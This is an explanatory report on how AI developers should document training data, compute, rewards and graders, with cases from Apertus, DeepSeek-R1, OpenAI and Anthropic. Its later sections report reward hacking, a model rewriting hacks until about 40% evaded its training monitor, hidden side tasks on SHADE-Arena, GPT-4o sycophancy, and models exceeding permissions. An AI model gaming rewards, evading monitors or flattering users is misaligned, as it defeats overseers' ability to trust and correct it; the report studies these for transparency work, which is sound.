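For pretraining, the most informative numbers are each source's share of the data and the ratio of tokens to parameters. Research from 2022 found that training is most efficient at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now go far beyond that ratio because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter version trained on the same number, or 1,875 per parameter. Readers therefore can't estimate the training compute from the parameter count alone.

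Mid-training uses a smaller, more selective dataset to strengthen particular skills or prepare the model for longer documents. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of its pretraining total. Developers differ on where pretraining ends. The Apertus team counts its last 1.5 trillion tokens as pretraining, although they include Wikipedia, translated texts and examples of instructions with answers. A clear list of the data matters more than the stage's label, because a researcher could wrongly assume that a "pretrained" model like this one had never seen an instruction.

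For supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which the model imitates example answers, the record should give the number of examples, their total length in tokens, how many times the model went through them, and who or what wrote the answers. Authorship is easy to overlook when the examples come from public datasets. The largest source of general instructions for Apertus was WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The Apertus team removed examples containing names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic", partly so that the model would not be confused about who had made it. Calling such data "public" is accurate, but readers also need to know that other companies' models wrote some of it.

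For reinforcement learning, the number of tasks means little without the number of attempts at each task, the typical length of an attempt and the share of attempts that the developer used for learning. What the graders reward needs a separate, fuller account. The record should also include the order of the stages. *Represented but misread* lists the post-training of OLMo 2 as supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5, reinforcement learning came before preference optimisation, and a final alignment stage followed. "Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning" would describe either model and hide this difference. Both developers released a checkpoint after every stage, so the researchers could follow how each model changed.

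Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer should name the teacher and its version, state whether the student learned only from the teacher's text or also from its token probabilities, and report the share of outputs discarded. The developer should also document models that only sort or score data, since they influence what the student learns. The Apertus team graded code for educational value by using a version of Alibaba's Qwen model to label part of the collection, then training a smaller model on those labels. OpenAI names three GPT models as sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, but also mentions "specialized internal and third-party models" without naming them. Outsiders therefore can't tell which of these unnamed models, if any, taught GPT-6 Astra to write code or decline dangerous requests.

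The record for an update after release should start from the released checkpoint and add the new training to the old totals. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* explains that Apertus 1.5 continued the pretraining of version 1.0, adding 4 trillion tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion for the 70B. A document that reported only the new tokens would suggest that the 70B model had trained on 2 trillion in total, rather than about 17 trillion. Even open projects can be late with this documentation. The developers' page, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, announced a context length of 262,144 tokens, four times the previous limit, but promised the technical report and intermediate checkpoints "in the coming weeks".

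OpenAI's EU summary is less helpful about updates. It applies to GPT-6 Astra and to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so unless OpenAI revises it, a customer can't use it to find out what data a later release added.

### Calculating the compute

A short formula gives a good estimate of the operations needed to train an ordinary language model:

C = 6ND

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens that the model processes, counting repeats. When a model reads one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2*N* operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4*N*, so the total is about 6*N* operations per token.

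For Apertus 70B, the calculation is:

C = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is 63 times the EU's rough threshold for a general-purpose model (10²³), 63% of its threshold for systemic risk (10²⁵) and about 6% of California's threshold (10²⁶). A model of this size would need almost 24 trillion tokens of pretraining to reach 10²⁵.

Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, *N* should count only the parameters each token uses. Apertus is a dense model, so every token uses nearly all the parameters. Its developers excluded about 2% of tokens from the learning objective to stop the model from memorising text word for word. The model still processed those tokens, so *D* remains 15 trillion.

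The formula also leaves out the compute used for attention, the operation that compares each token with the earlier ones in the same document. The published dimensions of Apertus 70B imply that attention adds at most about 4% to the estimate when the model processes 4,096 tokens at a time, but can add about 60% at 65,536 tokens. The team used such long inputs only briefly, so including attention would barely change the total, but a developer that trained mostly on long documents would need a formula that includes it.

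Reinforcement learning can add much more compute. The model has to write its attempts, known as rollouts, before it can learn from them. Writing takes about 2*N* operations per token, even if the developer discards the attempt, and learning from that token takes another 6*N*. If a model like Apertus 70B went through a reinforcement learning stage that used every token it wrote, its total training compute would reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 6.6 trillion of those tokens. A grader that is itself a large model would add further compute.

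Failed runs are missing too. To speed up training, the Apertus team switched to FP8, a less precise way of storing numbers, which made training about 26% faster. After roughly 300 billion tokens, the model's prediction error rose sharply, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and the old format. On the 70B model, 300 billion tokens take about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, so the abandoned stretch alone would exceed the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model, though it would be only 2% of the main run. The eight trials of data mixtures used far less compute, about 0.1% of the main run in total. These percentages could be very different for a company that experiments at a larger scale.

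Finally, generating synthetic data takes compute that the student model's 6*ND* leaves out, since that figure covers only training on the text. A 70-billion-parameter teacher uses about 1.4 × 10²³ operations to generate a trillion tokens, and one ten times larger uses ten times as many.

A developer should publish or file a compute total with a list of what it covers: pretraining, later stages, rollouts, discarded runs and synthetic data. Not every item has to count towards a legal threshold, but the regulator needs to see them all to decide which do. For Apertus 1.5 70B, the update's extra 2 trillion tokens add 8.4 × 10²³ operations and bring the pretraining total to about 7.1 × 10²⁴. Reporting the update alone would give a figure less than an eighth of that total.

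The number of processors alone doesn't show how much compute a training run used. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that most AI developers use, at a site in Texas. Calculating the compute also requires each chip's speed, the fraction of that speed the run achieved, and how long the run took. For example, if each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and the run achieved 40% of that speed, 100,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ operations in three days and 10²⁶ in 29 days. On the same number of GPUs, three months of training would use about three times as much compute as one month.

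### What complete documentation looks like

Apertus is an example of training documentation with almost nothing left out. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre CSCS led the project and released the first models in September 2025. The table summarises the training stages of the 70B model, based on the technical report.

| Stage | Amount | Main data or change |
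|---|---|---|
| Pretraining 1 | 5 trillion tokens | English educational web pages, multilingual web pages, code and a little mathematics |
| Pretraining 2 | 4 trillion tokens | More selective English web pages |
| Pretraining 3 | 3 trillion tokens | More mathematics |
| Pretraining 4 | 1.5 trillion tokens | DCLM-Edu replaces the earlier English data; stricter quality filter for major languages |
| Pretraining 5 | 1.5 trillion tokens | Adds Wikipedia, translations, better code and instruction examples |
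| Long-context extension | 225 billion tokens | Mostly data from pretraining 5, with long web pages and books; maximum input rises from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.18 million examples | Conversations, languages, mathematics, code and other tasks |
| Preference training | 453,235 prompts | Answers from five Llama and Qwen models and from Apertus itself |

For each pretraining stage, the report also lists every dataset and the number of tokens available in it. It gives the learning rates (how far each step moves the weights), the number of tokens in each step and the results of trials on smaller models. The team published the scripts that rebuild the data, the training code and the intermediate checkpoints.

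Some details would surprise someone who had read only the summary. The 8B model went straight from the first pretraining stage to the third after 7 trillion tokens. The team also deliberately repeated passages from out-of-copyright books up to 128 times to measure how much the model memorises, and added a small amount of synthetic "poison" to study how harmful data affects training. A company building on Apertus would want to know about the poison, and it can inspect the published examples.

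Hernández-Cano and colleagues also report that they expected a clear improvement in the last pretraining stage, when they lowered the learning rate and brought in their best data, but only the 8B model improved as expected. Their main hypothesis for the 70B model is that they had set its learning rate too low from the start, and they admit that the schedule left no time to test other values at that scale. These details are more useful to anyone planning a similar run than another benchmark score would be.

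The report still contains the kind of mistakes a checker should look for. According to the text, the fine-tuning data has about 3.8 million examples, but the table adds up to 4,184,087 and the category sizes in the text add up to roughly 4.6 million. According to one caption, pretraining had no rollbacks, but the next pages describe two, one after a suspected hardware fault and the other after the FP8 trial. These errors don't seem to affect any conclusion. The dataset is public, so anyone can count the examples to find the right number.

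### What a closed model's training section leaves out

The training section in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 consists of two paragraphs and a knowledge cutoff date. It says that the data included public web pages, public and private datasets and synthetic text, and that Anthropic removed duplicates and filtered the data with classifiers. It also says that post-training aimed at the values in Claude's published constitution. Four of the seven sentences about data concern the company's web crawler, which doesn't enter pages behind passwords and is easy for website owners to identify. These details are useful to website owners, but they take up much of a short section.

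With the Apertus report beside it, the gaps are easy to list. A reader of Anthropic's section can't learn:

- whether training began from random weights or from an earlier model, such as Fable 5
- how many stages there were, and whether they included mid-training
- how many parameters, tokens and operations the model required
- how much of the data was synthetic, licensed or from the web
- which "other models" wrote the synthetic data, and whether Anthropic made them
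- what the filters removed, or how much
- which post-training methods Anthropic used, and in what order
- which alternatives it tried and rejected

The section doesn't mention reinforcement learning. A heading about reward hacking, some 90 pages later, lets readers infer that Anthropic used it. A separate note says that contract workers helped with "preference selection", but it doesn't say how many choices they made or which training stage used those choices.

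OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a similar gap. Its opening summary attributes improvements in alignment partly to the composition of the pretraining data and partly to grading in reinforcement learning, but the training section, where readers would expect an explanation, describes neither change. A regulator who wanted to know whether the new data mixture made the model safer would have to ask OpenAI what the old mixture was, what had changed and whether the company had tested the two against each other.

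Publicly funded universities have less to lose from this kind of openness than companies that sell access to their models, and some details in a stage record could help a competitor. But commercial pressure doesn't fully explain how much companies disclose, because they differ widely. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 measures of disclosure. IBM scored 95, and the average was about 40. Training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

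The average had been 58 a year earlier. The researchers changed many of the measures in between and added new companies, so these changes may explain part of the fall. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model took 6 × 10²³ operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it disclosed neither. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of downloadable models, averaged only 30.

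### Rewriting a vague description

Suppose the Apertus team had described its supervised fine-tuning like this:

> After pretraining, the model underwent extensive fine-tuning on a diverse mix of high-quality data to make it helpful in many languages.

Nothing in that sentence is false, but it contains no number that anyone could check. "Extensive" could mean a thousand examples or a billion, and "high-quality" isn't tied to any test. A quick way to spot such sentences is to swap in the name of another model. If the sentence is still true, it describes the industry and not the model. Most of Anthropic's training section fails this check, since the section for version 5.2 is much the same.

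A better version, using the facts in the technical report, would be:

> The team trained the pretrained 70B model (Apertus-70B-2509) to follow instructions and hold conversations, using supervised fine-tuning. The data comprised 4,184,087 examples from public datasets: 34% multilingual conversations and instructions, 23% regional and less widely used languages, 13% financial and web tasks, 12% mathematics and reasoning, 10% general instructions and 9% code. Other AI models generated some of the answers, including those in the EuroBlocks and Llama-Nemotron datasets. The team excluded datasets whose licences restricted commercial use or redistribution, and removed examples that closely matched test questions. It chose the mixture after eight rounds of trials. In an earlier trial with a similar dataset and an unfinished 8B model, the licence filter lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge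 test, from 51.3% to 25.3%. The team accepted this loss to comply with the licences.

This takes fewer than 150 words, well within the EU form's recommended length. The sentence about MMLU is the most useful to readers, because it shows what the team gave up and lets others disagree with the decision. A company that cared more about general knowledge than about licences might choose differently.

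The rewrite still lacks a compute figure. To calculate one, the writer would need to know how long the examples are and how many times the model was trained on them. The examples would total about 1 billion tokens if they averaged 250 tokens each, and about 10 billion if they averaged 2,500. Even at 10 billion tokens, each pass through the examples would take less than 0.1% of the compute used in pretraining. A developer that described each stage at a length proportional to its compute would therefore write almost nothing about the stage that taught the model to answer questions.

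## Stating what each stage rewarded and reporting training mistakes

A reader who knows the data and compute used in every training stage still doesn't know which behaviour the developer rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, whether or not the coin was there. If the researchers had reported only that they "trained it to collect coins", they would have stated their aim honestly but misled readers about what the agent did.

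Most public descriptions of post-training give only an aim, as Anthropic does when it refers to the values in Claude's constitution. A good description also includes the objective (the quantity that training pushed up or down) and who or what measured that quantity.

### The objectives as formulas

Pretraining minimises the average of −log *p*, known as the next-token cross-entropy loss:

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ log p_θ(x_t | earlier tokens)

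Here θ stands for the model's weights, T is the number of tokens, and x_t is the true token at position t. Developers can disclose this objective in one sentence, along with any departure from it, such as leaving out 2% of tokens, as the Apertus team did.

Supervised fine-tuning normally uses the same formula but counts only the tokens in the example answers. The developer should state whether those answers included visible reasoning, because if they did, the model learned to imitate a style of reasoning as well as a style of answer.

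Reinforcement learning maximises a score. A common version subtracts a penalty for drifting away from an earlier model:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

- x is a task, and y is the model's response to it, including any visible reasoning and use of tools.
- r(x, y) is the reward, the score that the grader gives the response.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training produces that response.
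- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, usually the checkpoint at the start of the stage.
- E is the average over the tasks and the model's own responses.
- β sets the strength of the penalty.

The average after β is called the KL divergence. It is zero when each response has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the models' probabilities become more different.

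The value of β can matter a great deal. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, one blunt and one flattering. The reference model gives each a 50% chance, and the grader scores the flattering one a point higher. If training finds the best trade-off, the flattering answer becomes e^(1/β) times as likely as the blunt one. With β = 1, the model gives the flattering answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives the blunt answer about once in 22,000 tries.

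Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so readers can't interpret β unless the developer also gives the range of the rewards. Some developers drop the penalty, and they should say so.

### What to disclose about each reward

The symbol *r* covers most of what people disagree about. In practice it comes from three kinds of grader, and developers often mix them.

Automatic checks are cheap and consistent, but they can only check what someone has managed to write down as a rule.

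When developers train a model on people's choices between answers, a second model, the reward model, usually learns to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and in the usual method the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A gap of one point means 73%, and a gap of three points means 95%. Developers then train the main model to give answers that score highly. In its explanation of an experiment on hidden objectives, Anthropic points out that the reward model only imitates human judgement, and that the main model also learns from the reward model's mistakes.

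When a model grades against a written specification, such as a marking guide for one task or a general document like Claude's constitution, the developer controls the criteria directly. However, the grader can misread the criteria or score a persuasive answer too highly.

| | Automatic check | Human preferences | Model with a written specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what graded | The type of program, and who wrote the tests | Paid workers, experts or users, and roughly how many; the reward model trained on their choices | The grading model's name and version |
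| Criteria | What counts as a pass, and any partial credit | The instructions people received | The specification or a fair summary, and who wrote it |
| What the grader could see | Final answer, files or full record; visible reasoning or not | One answer or two; tool results; visible reasoning or not | The same, plus any reference answer |
| Shortcuts to look for | Writing code that only passes the tests; doing only the graded part | Flattery, length, a confident tone | Wrong answers that sound certain; phrases the grader likes |

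For a mixture, the developer should also give the weight of each reward, or at least say which one dominated.

Developers are most tempted to leave the last row blank. Anthropic's alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, shows how to report reward hacks, which are shortcuts that raise the reward without doing the task. Anthropic ran a key part of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, and the monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. Anthropic also described the hacks that the monitor missed. In some, the model completed only the part of the task that would be graded. In another, it stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it. Anthropic also let Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor reliably caught. The monitor still caught them all after one rewrite, but about 40% got past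 it after up to ten rounds in which the model could read the monitor's reasoning.

The same document explains a deliberate reward well. Early users at Anthropic had seen the model take destructive shortcuts and exceed its permissions, so the company added training tasks that penalised both. Those tasks gave no reward for finishing the job, because rewarding completion could have taught the model to misbehave more discreetly. Anthropic explains the reward, the reason for it and the alternative it avoided in a few sentences that reveal no obvious trade secret.

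Developers should also report how often a model reasons about its grader during training. Anthropic saw more of this reasoning in Mythos 5 than in earlier models, including Opus 4.8. A model that works out what the grader rewards may behave differently when it infers that it isn't being graded.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a worked example

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper describing how it trained its reasoning model R1. The paper remains one of the more useful public accounts of what a commercial developer rewarded during training.

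DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It rewarded the model for correct answers, which a program checked, and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model at this stage because it expected R1-Zero to exploit one.

Its algorithm compares several attempts at the same task:

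A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

A_i is how strongly training makes attempt *i* more or less likely, r_i is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the whole group. If four of 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, A_i is +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are correct, the model learns nothing from their accuracy, so the stage record needs to include the share of attempts used for learning.

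R1-Zero reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then trained R1 itself in four stages.

| Stage | What DeepSeek rewarded or selected | Role of visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning | Thousands of long example answers, some of them cleaned-up outputs from R1-Zero | DeepSeek chose and edited examples for readable reasoning |
| 2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning | Correct answers and consistent language | The language reward measured the share of words in the target language |
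| 3. Supervised fine-tuning | About 600,000 reasoning examples, keeping correct answers, and 200,000 others | DeepSeek dropped reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code |
| 4. Reinforcement learning on all tasks | Correct answers, helpfulness and harmlessness | The helpfulness grader saw only the final answer; the harmlessness grader saw the reasoning too |

The entry for stage 4 is useful to anyone who studies R1's reasoning for signs of harmful intent. A grader scored that reasoning for harmlessness, so finding no such signs is weaker evidence that the model had no harmful intent. DeepSeek also reports that the language reward slightly lowered the model's performance, and that the company kept the reward because people found the results easier to read.

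The paper is less clear about stage 3, though two more sentences would have settled both of the open questions. DeepSeek used its V3 model to judge some answers against reference answers, but doesn't make clear whether V3 was also given the visible reasoning. If it was, it could have favoured examples whose reasoning looked respectable. DeepSeek also writes that it fine-tuned "DeepSeek-V3-Base" at this stage. It may have gone back to the pretrained model and used stages 1 and 2 only to generate data, or it may have used the name loosely for the model that came out of stage 2.

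Other developers of downloadable models vary in how much they disclose. MiniMax disclosed that it trained the reasoning of its M1 model against a reward model, and that M1 learned to exploit the reward model's bias toward length. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 doesn't specify whether the graders in its final stage saw the reasoning or only the answers.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's account of a failed update to GPT-4o, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), shows why a description of training should include how rewards were weighted against each other. The update reached ChatGPT users by 25 April 2025 and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

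OpenAI had changed several things at once, including its use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A new reward doesn't need much weight to do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the user signal scores the flattering one 0.5 points higher. The flattering answer gets the higher total reward once the user signal has more than 40% of the primary signal's weight.

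Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But the new reward had trained the model to win the same kind of approval those users were expressing, so the trial was a poor check on that reward. OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy.

Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative.

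OpenAI names the signal it added, the tests the model passed, the test it lacked and the warning it overrode. It doesn't give the weights, the amount of feedback data or a fuller description of the primary signal. An outside researcher could therefore learn the general lesson but couldn't reproduce the mistake to see which change caused it. Users got this account only after the harm was public. If OpenAI had said at launch that it had started using thumbs-up data as a reward, people would have had a reason to look for flattery.

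### Graders that saw Claude's reasoning

The second case concerns what graders could see. Anthropic's policy is not to train against Claude's visible reasoning. The published card for Claude Opus 4.5 at first omitted this policy, and Anthropic added a paragraph about it on 5 December 2025. Several models turned out to have been trained against their visible reasoning despite the policy.

Anthropic disclosed in its risk update for Mythos Preview that a technical error had let reward code access the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

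Such exposure leaves less reason to trust that a model's reasoning will show any intent to misbehave, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* explains.

Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, counts two earlier incidents. Anthropic later found the problem in newer models too. The figures for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 below come from a comment on the forum copy of Redwood's post.

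| Model | Episodes in which graders could see the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | No figure; Redwood blames unclear priorities |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first error | Less than 0.01%, mostly near the end of training |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, second error | Affected; Anthropic's update gives no separate figures |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Far fewer than Opus 4.7 |
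| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "A small fraction" |

In the last row, Anthropic discloses less than it did for Mythos Preview two months earlier, when it gave the share and the affected tasks. A small fraction could mean 0.01% or 5%, and Anthropic attributes it only to "technical errors".

Anthropic doesn't know whether the exposure significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it could have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate in cases with long reasoning rose from about 0% in earlier models to about 3.8% in Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was also more capable in general, which could explain the rise. According to the commenter, the lower exposure in Opus 4.8 made no significant difference to its results on that test. This is mildly reassuring,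 though the two models differ in other ways.

Commenters also argued about whether the graders would have used the reasoning. One thought that a program checking whether an office task was complete would ignore it, so nothing would change. This is plausible for simple checks, but Anthropic states that the graders exposed to the reasoning included preference models in some cases. A preference model could well give a lower score to reasoning that contains a plan to cheat.

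Anthropic also disclosed two less direct influences. It filtered some fine-tuning data with tools that could read the reasoning, and it trained Mythos Preview early on with transcripts from older Claude models, which had themselves learned from transcripts of still older ones. The oldest models had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer could therefore fix every grader and still pass on a habit acquired several models earlier.

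### What Redwood criticised

Redwood is less worried about this harm than about the process that allowed it. Anthropic had already found a similar error in Opus 4.6, and Redwood thinks it should have changed its procedures then so that the error couldn't happen again. Redwood expects such mistakes to become more likely as companies hand more of their development work to AI, and more dangerous as models improve.

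It also argues that Anthropic could have caught the larger error with little work, by having someone read 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance of seeing at least one bad sample is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. Redwood estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for checking new training tasks would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

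The first error affected 0.01% of episodes, so a random sample of 100 would have had about a 1% chance of including an affected one. A 95% chance would have required roughly 30,000 samples. For rare cases, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and checks whether the reward changes. This seems better than sampling because it also shows whether the exposure made any difference.

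Redwood's criticism holds up well because checking what a grader receives is such a basic precaution. Redwood does admit that it is guessing about how Anthropic works internally, and hindsight makes any bug look easy to find. It also concedes that Anthropic's safety argument didn't rely much on readable reasoning, so Anthropic may have been more careful elsewhere.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered Redwood point by point. In a later assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic writes that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage bad behaviour, and that it will regularly publish what it learns about alignment outside its system cards. These promises are welcome, but they don't explain why the exposure recurred. In the passage disclosing the 8% error, Anthropic also doesn't explain how staff found it. Readers need to know this because a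 company that found an error by luck has probably missed others.

### OpenAI made the same mistake

Redwood's post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning away from graders, but it soon emerged that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. OpenAI discovered this by building a detection system and running it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's report, which OpenAI had shared with Redwood in draft. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

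OpenAI argued that the damage was probably small. Showing the reasoning to the grader had no easily measurable effect on the rewards, and the model's score on a test of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning) stayed fairly constant over the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found the monitorability score unaffected. Redwood largely agreed, saying the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models.

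Redwood's remaining doubt is about rare behaviour. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its average monitorability score stayed the same. This would involve only about 15 attempts in a million. (Redwood's post gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.) That would hardly matter in a small training run, but frontier runs are enormous. Redwood couldn't tell whether such weak pressure would be enough to teach the model this, because OpenAI treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive.

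A percentage alone can mislead. If the run used ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, 1.5% of it is 150 billion tokens. Redwood also asks for the average difference between rewards from graders that can and can't see the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of all rewards. This figure would reveal little about a company's methods, and developers that find an exposure should publish it.

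### Proposals for routine disclosure

Both companies reported their errors voluntarily. Several groups have proposed ways to make reporting routine.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) asked developers to consider how their decisions affect the usefulness of visible reasoning for oversight. The industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, went further in its January 2026 *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which recommends that developers build standard tests of monitorability and report the results in model cards "as appropriate". It also recommends that, all else equal, they avoid training reasoning to "look nice".

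*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers report four indicators: how natural the chain of thought is, how faithfully it reflects the model's actual reasoning, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the chain of thought helps them do so. Developers would also give outside parties access to the chain of thought. In an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company reported all four indicators, but each had been reported by at least one developer, which is strong evidence that reporting them is practical.

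The tests are also becoming easier to share. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's test suite and the code for its main metric. Anthropic reports results from the same group's tests in its cards.

Redwood Research proposes that companies disclose enough about their models' architectures for scientists to judge whether a model could do much more complex reasoning without writing it down. It suggests measuring "opaque serial depth", roughly the number of steps a model can take in sequence without producing readable text. Outside evaluators would verify the figures.

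These proposals mostly measure the finished model, and they can't replace a statement about training. As Redwood's example of the rare dangerous goal shows, a monitorability score can stay the same while training removes the few sentences that a safety researcher most wants to see. A developer should publish both the test results and an account of what its graders saw.

### Objections

The most serious objection is commercial, because the scale of reinforcement learning, the mix of tasks and the exact marking guides could all help a competitor. Anthropic redacted parts of its discussion of the 8% error to protect intellectual property. But disclosing that a grader saw the reasoning, and in what share of attempts, reveals very little. Developers could give the total size of the run to an outside reviewer instead of publishing it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has already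 reviewed nonpublic evidence from Anthropic for the risk report on Opus 4.6 and published its opinion.

Redwood has a different objection, that too much attention to this one mistake could distract companies from larger causes of unreliable reasoning. Fine-tuning on an older model's outputs can pass on that model's habits, and rewarding the final answer can also affect the reasoning before it. Redwood thinks either could easily matter more than a small accidental exposure. This is a good reason for the disclosure to also cover where example reasoning came from and how it was filtered.

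Some training on visible reasoning may be harmless or even useful. DeepSeek's language reward, for example, made R1's reasoning easier for people to follow. Treating every such reward as a failure would push developers to hide sensible choices, so the disclosure should describe what the grader did with the reasoning and let readers judge.

Careful wording can also leave out relevant facts. OpenAI told METR in 2025 that it had put no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide bad reasoning. A company could truthfully write that even if a grader had read all the reasoning for some other purpose. It would be much harder for a company to evade a question about which graders could see the reasoning, and in what share of attempts.

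Finally, openness exposes companies to criticism. Redwood could criticise Anthropic in detail only because Anthropic had published the details, while a company that never checked its graders would have had nothing to report. Asking every developer the same question would reduce this unfairness, particularly if "we have not checked" counted as an answer and appeared in the card.

A complete answer can be short. For an invented model, it might read:

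> Reinforcement learning used automatic checks for 70% of attempts and a grading model with a written guide for 30%. We did not intend to show visible reasoning to either. After training, we ran an automatic test of all training tasks and found that the grading model had received it in 0.4% of all attempts, all on office tasks in the last week of training. Hiding the reasoning from the grading model changed the average reward by 0.02 standard deviations. We did not retrain the model. The trained model's fine-tuning data included reasoning from our previous model, which we filtered only for correct answers.

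## Describing a capability test so that its score can be interpreted

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. It scored 70.3% with different software around the model. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both figures from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. Both are correct, so anyone who publishes one of them has to say which setup produced it.

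### Two scores for one model

In each game, the model sees a grid of coloured cells, chooses actions and has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. The score depends on how many actions it takes. A model gets 100% if it finishes every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline, which is the median among people who completed that level. The baseline excludes people who failed the level, so matching it is harder than matching the average tester. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

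ARC Prize runs the games in two ways. Its standard harness, or scaffold, gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for the earlier GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort.

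| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
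| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

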